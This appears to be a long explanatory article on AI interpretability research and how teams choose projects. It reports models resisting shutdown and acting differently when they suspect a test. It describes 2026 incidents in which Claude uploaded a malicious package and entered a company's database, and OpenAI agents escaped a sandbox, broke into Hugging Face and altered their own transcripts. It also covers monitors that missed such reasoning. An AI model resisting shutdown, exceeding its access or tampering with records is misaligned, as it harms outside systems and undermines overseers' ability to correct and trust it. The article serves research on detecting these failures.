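Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite advance notice, it wrote just after the warning that it had to finish the task or save its progress. That suggested a conflict between two instructions. The researchers tested this by resolving or removing the conflict, as shown in the last three rows. The clarified instructions also ended resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, across 500 runs of each.

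Rewording the instructions may not stop shutdown resistance everywhere. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's study of 13 models over more than 100,000 trials, also found that wording strongly affects resistance. But stricter instructions didn't end it, and in Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. In Google DeepMind's set-up, Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's own.

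A reader of the post objected that "ambiguous instructions" is the wrong explanation, arguing that the model does work out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and merely gives explicit instructions more weight. Developers can't write an instruction for every situation in which such reasoning leads somewhere harmful. A member of the team replied that reasoning about one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency. They agree about the data but disagree about whether the narrow reasoning is already a concern, and further analysis of this environment would not settle that.

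Text alone was enough here because Gemini wrote down its reasons and the suspected cause was in the prompt, which anyone could edit. Test awareness is harder to remove by editing the prompt because a model infers from the whole scenario that it is being tested. A sentence insisting that everything is real might look like another sign of a test. Gemini's reasoning contained such suspicions too. In 33% of the original failures, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after advance notice, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

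### Natural language autoencoders

To steer Sonnet 4.5, the team needed candidate directions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary text instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses three copies of the model:

1. The first copy stays fixed and supplies an activation h.
2. The second, the *verbaliser*, receives h and writes an explanation.
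3. The third, the *reconstructor*, receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ.

Training rewards the second and third copies for making ĥ similar to h. The principle is the same as in an SAE, except that h is encoded as a paragraph instead of a list of latents. An explanation that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The explanations became more informative during training, even though training didn't directly reward accuracy or readability. They can still contain false claims, because training doesn't penalize a false sentence if the reconstructor can still rebuild the activation. One explanation mentioned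 the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text.

A researcher can catch that kind of error by reading the prompt, but can't check a claim about what the model was considering in the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool is also slow because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation.

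In safety tests, the NLA's explanations often mentioned a test when Claude's own text didn't. This happened 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. In real conversations, it happened less than 1% of the time. That low rate is reassuring, because an NLA whose explanations mentioned tests everywhere would be useless. But these percentages don't show that recognising a test changed what Claude did. To show that, researchers would have to suppress the recognition, as they did in Sonnet 4.5.

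A more ordinary bug in an early version of Opus 4.6 provided a better test of NLAs. The model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. In a version of the auditing game, auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them.

### The Jacobian lens

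The *Jacobian lens* is the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons. It produces a ranked list of words and doesn't involve training a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) defines it with one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Each entry in the matrix measures how much a small change in one coordinate at layer ℓ changes one coordinate at the end. The average covers 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, the lens skips all the remaining layers and uses the matrix in their place:

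word scores = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last layer's output into logits, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.

Suppose h = (2, 1), and W takes the score for "lunch" from the first coordinate and the score for "test" from the second. An older tool, the *logit lens*, applies W directly, so "lunch" leads 2 to 1. If J(ℓ) leaves the first coordinate alone and triples the second, the activation becomes (2, 3) and "test" leads. This ignores norm and softmax, which wouldn't change the order here. J(ℓ) corrects for differences in how a model's middle layers and its last layer represent things.

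When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. In the middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which track progress through the count, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and ablating these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. This finding agrees with the earlier steering result but comes from a different method.

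The lens has several limitations. It only has vectors for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. It averages over many prompts, so it misses what a representation does only in a particular context. The lists it produces are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also does not pick up most of a model's features, so a feature could influence an action without appearing as a word.

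Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to particular token positions that distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each cluster and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, the lens found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary.

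### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, with in-depth investigations of three.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Claude then used leaked credentials from one of those machines to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that Claude had acted this way because it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks that claim was too strong to base on what Claude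 wrote about itself.

Most of the evidence against the first account came from text. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 examined each piece of output from the incident separately and judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Claude had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1%. So the model could recognise the signs, but something in the context led it to read them differently.

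The team also edited the transcript and let Claude continue from there. When Claude was about to commit to the upload plan, adding realistic details increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%, but the share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45%. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Claude 90% of the time if it came last, but only 40% if Claude had taken three more turns since. This suggests that Claude's actions depended more on the course it was already following than on its stated view of the environment.

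The researchers then examined the model's internals. Claude referred to the environment as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), an NLA explanation indicated that the environment was real. The researchers also used a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Signals for words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of tokens in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

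These effects are small, and some could have an innocent explanation. NLA explanations for 4% of Claude's answers to follow-up questions mentioned rationalising, in phrases like "building a justification for continuing". But Claude was writing an argument for continuing, so the explanation may only describe the text. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, partly because researchers have more experience with them.

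The new tools therefore added little to a case that rested on text and edited reruns, but there is still a reason to develop them. The team tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

### Behaviours that small models don't have

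These behaviours occur in models that can read a folder of emails, use software and notice that a scenario is implausible. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models can't do these tasks, so they have no such behaviour to explain. Similarly, Nanda says that even a year before the Sonnet 4.5 case, models weren't capable enough for researchers to study test awareness in this way.

It is harder to say how the behaviours grow with model size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their commercial models, so most available comparisons are between model generations, which also differ in training.

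| Behaviour | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks about being in a test | Sonnet 4.5, earlier snapshot and final version | More in the final version |
| Remarks about being in a test | Sonnet 5 and earlier Claude models | Significantly more in Sonnet 5 |
| Solving problems without written reasoning | Mythos 5.2 and earlier Claude models | Much better in Mythos 5.2 |
| Reasoning that a monitor can follow | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Less in GPT-6 Astra |

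The two snapshots in the first row are the same model at different stages of training, so test awareness should not be treated as simply an effect of size. It also occurs outside the largest models. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports many clear cases in Haiku 4.5, the small model of its family. Haiku 4.5's size is not public, but it may well be far larger than the models in most circuit studies. Anthropic found that test awareness had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour.

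The last two rows come from *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which gives them as a reason to monitor activations directly. Unwritten reasoning also makes a model harder to investigate. The Gemini study worked because the model wrote down why it didn't comply. If a newer model reaches the same decision without writing down its reasons, researchers lose their easiest source of hypotheses.

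Evidence about the effect of model size is scarcest for *introspective reports*, in which a model describes its own internal states. The Jacobian lens study argues that Claude can put a small set of its representations into words and keep a concept active internally when asked, but it doesn't show how large a model must be to do this.

Running the same test scenarios on every size of an open model family such as Qwen3 would give a cleaner measurement. Researchers would record both what the models write and whether a probe can tell tests from ordinary use. The internal signal might appear in smaller models than the behaviour does, because Armstrong and colleagues transferred other directions between models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. If it does, researchers could study how a small model represents a test, but they would need a larger one to see how that representation changes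 the model's behaviour.

Researchers can also train the behaviour into a model. Hua describes a project at MATS, a research training programme, that trained models to act differently when they recognise a test. Knowing which behaviour was trained in makes it easier to check a method. But a trained-in behaviour may work differently from one that nobody intended, as the AuditBench results also suggest.

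### Access to large models

Investigators may have to work from text even when a company invites them to study a closed model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

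The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had looked for ways to alter them. METR found small successful changes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the model looked unreadable only because nobody read its activations, but concedes that the tools for such long episodes are immature. Anthropic's researchers had full access and newer tools and still got only weak evidence from inside the model, which supports Henry's concession. METR is now investigating the Claude incidents too, under an initial eight-week agreement that includes access to transcripts and employees.

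Researchers outside the company that built a model can still learn a good deal about its behaviour without access to its activations. Palisade ran its shutdown experiments on 13 models, and Google DeepMind tested its instructions on two OpenAI models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of what Claude wrote.

Outsiders need open models to study activations, and the new tools are available for some fairly large ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and several trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs). A comment on instagraham's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a forum post about the release, lists NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The J++ lens has public code and an online demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. *J-Space*, a tutorial, reproduces a small Jacobian lens example on an open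 model.

Outsiders may have to choose tools for the largest open models by how much compute they need. Training an NLA means running reinforcement learning on two copies of the model while a third supplies the activations, which few groups could afford at a trillion parameters. The Jacobian lens is more realistic at that size because it needs one matrix per layer, calculated from 1,000 prompts.

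## What research groups concluded about choosing projects

The main evidence about which tasks a team should take on is what research groups have written about their own choices. Experiments can compare two methods on one task, but they can't show whether the team should have chosen a different task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) it admits to "significant tactical errors" in that work. Outsiders would have struggled to learn this from the team's papers, since papers mostly report what worked.

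Such accounts have no control group, though. Nobody knows what the team would have found if it had spent 2024 differently. The groups also influence one another. The DeepMind team thanks several Anthropic researchers for comments on its draft, so it means less than it might when both companies reach similar conclusions. And stories get neater in the retelling. The team's main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it puts the rate of misaligned actions after steering at roughly 8%, which was about the highest result among 14 directions. (It adds that its views come from many projects, not just this one.)

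These accounts are most convincing when a team made a prediction that failed, as the DeepMind team did about SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts. They are weaker evidence about what other researchers should work on.

### Google DeepMind's rules for a project

The team used to aim for a complete account of how a network works. It now starts from a practical goal that would help make more powerful AI safe, then looks for a *proxy task*, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model that already shows it.

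The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test. The team managed to lower it, but couldn't say what a smaller, nonzero error would let anyone do.

Some projects have a proxy task from the start. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. They built a dataset in which every example had such a cue and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by ablating the directions for the unwanted concept during fine-tuning.

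Other projects start from curiosity and find a task later. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model's next-token predictions with those of the model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The original model could continue quite well from "Wait", so perhaps it could already backtrack but couldn't tell when to do so. To test this, they let the original model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

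For exploratory work like this, the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, and stops every few days to ask whether it has found anything interesting. If nobody has found a task that tests the idea by the end, the team recommends moving on or extending the limit once. The test shouldn't rely on interpretability's own concepts. Showing that a vector makes a model resort to blackmail more often is better evidence than showing that the examples that most activate a latent seem to involve test awareness.

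The team also tries the simplest methods first (prompting, reading the model's reasoning, prefilling, steering and probing) because more complex methods have more settings to tune and more places for bugs. Simplicity depends on what a group already has, so a group with trained cross-layer transcoders should use attribution graphs routinely. Simple methods can still leave part of a problem unexplained. Clearer instructions ended shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Palisade later found that some Codex models, which OpenAI built for programming, occasionally resist shutdown despite such instructions. The DeepMind team can only guess why, because it has no access to those models' internals.

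The team wants an especially convincing goal and proxy task for projects on toy models or GPT-2 small, because it worries that researchers will end up studying quirks that don't occur in frontier models. It applies the same standard to models deliberately trained to misbehave, though it still uses them when they have one specific, known flaw.

This is sensible for behaviours that small models lack. It would be too strict as a rule about size alone, because some attention heads and directions recur in models of very different sizes.

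### Jack Lindsey's team and Anthropic's new priorities

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic works more loosely, Lindsey told the DeepMind team for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team picks an interesting question or behaviour, then tries features, probes, steering and prefilling until someone works out what is going on. Lindsey finds a measurable task useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on one earlier.

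In one of these projects, researchers led by Christina Lu studied what the "assistant" character of a chat model is. After a month or two without a clear aim, they noticed that the strongest pattern of variation in their data seemed to be a direction for being the assistant. This gave them something to measure for the first time, such as whether keeping that signal high makes a model harder to jailbreak. A proxy task chosen on the first day might not have produced anything useful.

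The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows another danger of fixing a target early. The researchers could reasonably look for vectors that suppressed test awareness. If they had looked for vectors that produced misbehaviour instead, they would have found some, but they could no longer have learned anything about the model from that misbehaviour.

The DeepMind team thinks this freedom suits Lindsey's group because the group has good judgement and is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is plenty left to discover. That seems right, and it means most outsiders should be slower to copy the approach, because someone exploring an open model that thousands of people have already studied is less likely to find something new.

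In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability work as a whole had moved towards more immediate uses. Its main aim had been to break models into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

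Both companies now favour work with a practical use, but they disagree somewhat about methods. The DeepMind team was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning, while Lindsey is more worried about what newer models leave out of theirs. They may differ only because the statements were made a year apart, but finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

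### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. (Gao was giving a personal opinion, not OpenAI's.)

Gao first argues that some explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values or by using a debugger, which shows what the program does at each step. Printing gives a few clues at a time, and the programmer may never notice that a basic assumption is wrong. Similarly, if a scheming model and an honest one pass the same tests, more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them.

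The second argument is that more powerful AI will probably differ a lot from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

The DeepMind team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, so it is less worried about this. The team also points to obstacles to complete understanding, such as persistent SAE error and backup heads, which make ablation results hard to interpret. It would keep the ambitious work as one of several approaches and judge it by what it achieves on real tasks.

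Gao thinks ambitious work already has good ways to measure progress. One is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and see whether the model still performs well. Tigges and colleagues later did this for individual neurons. Another is to test circuits more strictly than ordinary ablation does. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of. Gao takes this as room for improvement, but researchers can't compare methods that all score zero, so they have to use weaker tests for now.

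The 26 heads in the circuit for indirect object identification have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. In weight-sparse models, Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because its models were trained in a way that encouraged small circuits, but Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. The plan is to start with smaller models, because fully understanding GPT-1 might reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to understand.

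One reader replied that complete understanding is impossible because a model contains far more detail than a person can keep in mind. In the reader's view, taking one question at a time doesn't help, because a certain answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. And if good but uncertain answers are enough, it isn't clear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. The reader still likes most of the ambitious projects and expects many of them to remain useful for very different AI systems. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

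Another reader made what seems to me the better argument for Gao's side.

Pragmatic tools produce warning signals, but developers who train a model until the signal disappears may have hidden the problem instead of solving it. Researchers who understand the cause could correct it directly. Recent work by Shone and Dunlap shows that this worry is realistic. They examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. But they found this by comparing neurons before and after training, without a complete account of any model, so the finding supports the case for partial understanding as much as the case for complete understanding.

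### Curiosity and breakthroughs

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind DeepMind's rules. Ngo thinks that asking which project will have the most impact, or be useful within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

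Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps, so anyone who thinks such steps can greatly reduce the risk should usually favour them. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the danger.

The DeepMind team accepts that its time limits might prevent some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much research should be undirected. But the team suspects that the field already does too much undirected research because researchers enjoy it. The team applies the two-week limit to each approach, so a researcher whose first approach fails can try a second one on the same problem. Work on something like a new architecture may need longer.

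Neither side has much evidence. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and we don't know how many equally curious people found nothing. The team's view that researchers spend too much time on curiosity-driven work is also an impression, and the team admits it can't easily tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse engineering. Much of the dispute is about whether modest steps can make powerful AI safe, which no interpretability experiment will settle.

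### When a proxy task misleads

A proxy task can also reward the wrong thing. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie that the model planned more carefully.

The auditing game with the hidden objective, which the team admires, has a similar weakness. Text search did well because the dataset included the suspicious documents used to train the model, and a model that acquired a hidden goal by accident wouldn't come with such documents. The team recommends continuing to ask how someone could do well on the task without making progress toward the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the task when it stops being informative.

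*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the DeepMind team, goes further and argues that focusing on measurable tasks draws effort away from understanding models. Interpretability takes extra work, but reviewers compare it with methods that skip this work and only need to score well. Projects then survive if they beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The paper's example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which can invent thoughts the model didn't have and doesn't show which part of an activation led to which claim.

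The DeepMind team says that understanding a model's behaviour can itself be a project's task. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model deceives people can test her explanation by predicting the smallest change to the prompt that will stop the deception, then trying it. For a project like this, beating other methods matters less than getting a surprising prediction right.

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built helped auditors find a hidden motive, so the criticism of NLAs is fair but incomplete. A tool that sometimes produces made-up claims can still be a good source of hypotheses if someone checks them.

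### Whether mechanisms are the right level

In a 2025 article, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour researchers shouldn't expect to reduce to mechanisms a person can follow. They would rather start from patterns spread across many neurons and work downwards. When DeepMind's team changed course, Hendrycks commented that the disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable.

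The team partly agrees. In a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it suggests that networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main influences on their behaviour. It also suggests that they have a long tail of messy rules of thumb that matter for performance. Interpretability's successes so far have come from the clear structure. Cammarata is more optimistic and thinks most of the mess came from older architectures and weak tools.

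In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts replies to a related complaint that interpretability has contributed little to AI's progress. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to build one of the best classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that understanding one mechanism can be useful, but not that anyone could explain a deception in the same way.

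Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection applies most strongly to attempts to explain large models completely. It applies less to probes and steering vectors, which already work with patterns across many neurons. Someone who accepts the objection would therefore choose to study a direction before a circuit. The head-to-head tests also suggest this choice when the concept is known.

### Advice on model size and first projects

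In guidance last updated in September 2025, Nanda advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research, starting with two to four weeks of small projects that take one to five days each. After that, Nanda recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks, reviewing progress after each and switching projects unless the current one is going very well. Coming up with good ideas takes the longest to learn, so a first project can extend an existing paper.

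GPT-2 small is fine for practising techniques. For research, Nanda recommends the TransformerLens library for detailed experiments on models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and nnsight for larger ones. With nnsight, people can also run some experiments on models hosted elsewhere, including one with 405 billion parameters. Nanda suggested the Qwen3 family as a default because it has a good range of sizes and most of its models are dense. Newer models are now available, but a family with many sizes is still convenient because a researcher can look for the smallest model that has the behaviour being studied and then check the result in a larger one.

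A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* would start much smaller, by completely explaining one-layer models, then two-layer models, then four-layer models. That makes sense if the goal is to develop methods for complete understanding, but anyone who wants to explain a particular behaviour has to start with a model that has it.

Since Nanda's guide was published, single neurons and ready-made NLAs have made it easier to choose a first target. Both are worth trying before training a new dictionary.

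### An illustration: why does a model flatter its users?

In this invented example, two researchers with one GPU server want to know why chat models flatter people. Flattery in general is too vague to measure, so they test how a model marks short stories. They collect 200 stories, half of which teachers rated as good and half as poor. They show the model each story twice, once with "I wrote this" and once with "A stranger wrote this", and ask for a mark from 1 to 9 each time. They measure flattery as the average difference between the two marks.

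They begin with the smallest model and work up.

| Model | Good stories minus poor stories | "I wrote this" minus "A stranger wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The smallest model gives higher marks to users' own stories, but it can barely tell a good story from a poor one, so it has no real judgement for this bias to distort. The researchers choose the 4B model, the smallest that clearly favours users' own stories and can also tell good stories from poor ones. Its weights take up about 8 GB at two bytes per parameter, which leaves plenty of room on the server.

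They first ask the model to mark every story as if a stranger had written it, and the difference falls from 1.1 to 0.3. That would be enough if they only wanted to reduce flattery, but they want to know the cause, so they keep editing the prompt. A story introduced with "I wrote this, and I think it's bad" gets lower marks than one attributed to a stranger. This suggests the model follows the user's apparent opinion of the story, rather than simply giving authors higher marks.

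When the user says "I wrote this", the model may represent the story as better, or it may represent the quality correctly and still give a higher mark. The researchers can name the concept and have labelled examples, so they choose to study a direction. They train a probe to tell good stories from poor ones using only the versions attributed to strangers, then apply it to the "I wrote this" versions. If the probe's score rises along with the marks, the first explanation is more likely. If the score hardly changes, the flattery seems to arise elsewhere, though they still have to check that steering along the probe's direction changes the marks.

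Next they subtract the average activation on the strangers' versions from the average on the users' versions to get a "user wrote it" direction, and steer against it. For comparison, they steer against a direction for praise and 20 random directions of the same length.

| Direction subtracted | Mark for "I wrote this" | Mark for "A stranger wrote this" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
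| User wrote it | 6.3 | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| Praise | 5.9 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Random, average of 20 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

If their proxy task had been to lower the marks for users' own stories, the praise direction would have scored best, even though it only makes the model mark everyone more harshly. A model that gave every story a 5 would also eliminate the difference between the two marks, so they check that good stories still score higher than poor ones.

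The result for the "user wrote it" direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the direction was built from the same contrast that subtracting it removes. A better test is to predict something new. If the direction represents what the user hopes to hear, subtracting it should also reduce flattery about business plans, and in written reviews as well as in marks.

**A check against false findings.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, SAEs and even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

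The two researchers train the same probe on a copy of Qwen3-4B with random weights. If the probe predicts quality almost as well there, it is probably picking up something like a story's length. Testing the model's 36 layers also gives them 36 chances of a lucky result, so they choose the layer using half of the stories and report results on the other half.

They repeat the experiment on a second model family, using Gemma 3 4B, after checking that it flatters people too. Building a new direction from the same prompts takes less work than carrying over the old one. They decide beforehand to count the finding as the same if the probe's score hardly changes and steering at least halves the difference without changing the marks for strangers by more than 0.2, even if the layer differs. If the Gemma results don't meet these criteria, they should limit their claim to Qwen3. A run on Qwen3-14B shows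 whether the finding also holds in a larger model.

**When to stop.** Before they begin, the researchers set dates for deciding whether to continue. If the flattery disappears on day 3 when they reword the prompts, they change the prompts or drop the project. If no direction has beaten the random ones by day 10, they spend the remaining days searching neurons, or Gemma Scope 2's ready-made latents, for a cause they hadn't thought of. On day 14 they show the results to someone outside the project. If they have used the explanation to correctly predict something new, they write it up. Otherwise they can extend the project once, for a fixed time.

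They should look for a circuit only if they still have a question that needs one, such as which heads carry information about the author to the place where the model computes the mark. The one-digit marks would help, since each is a single token.
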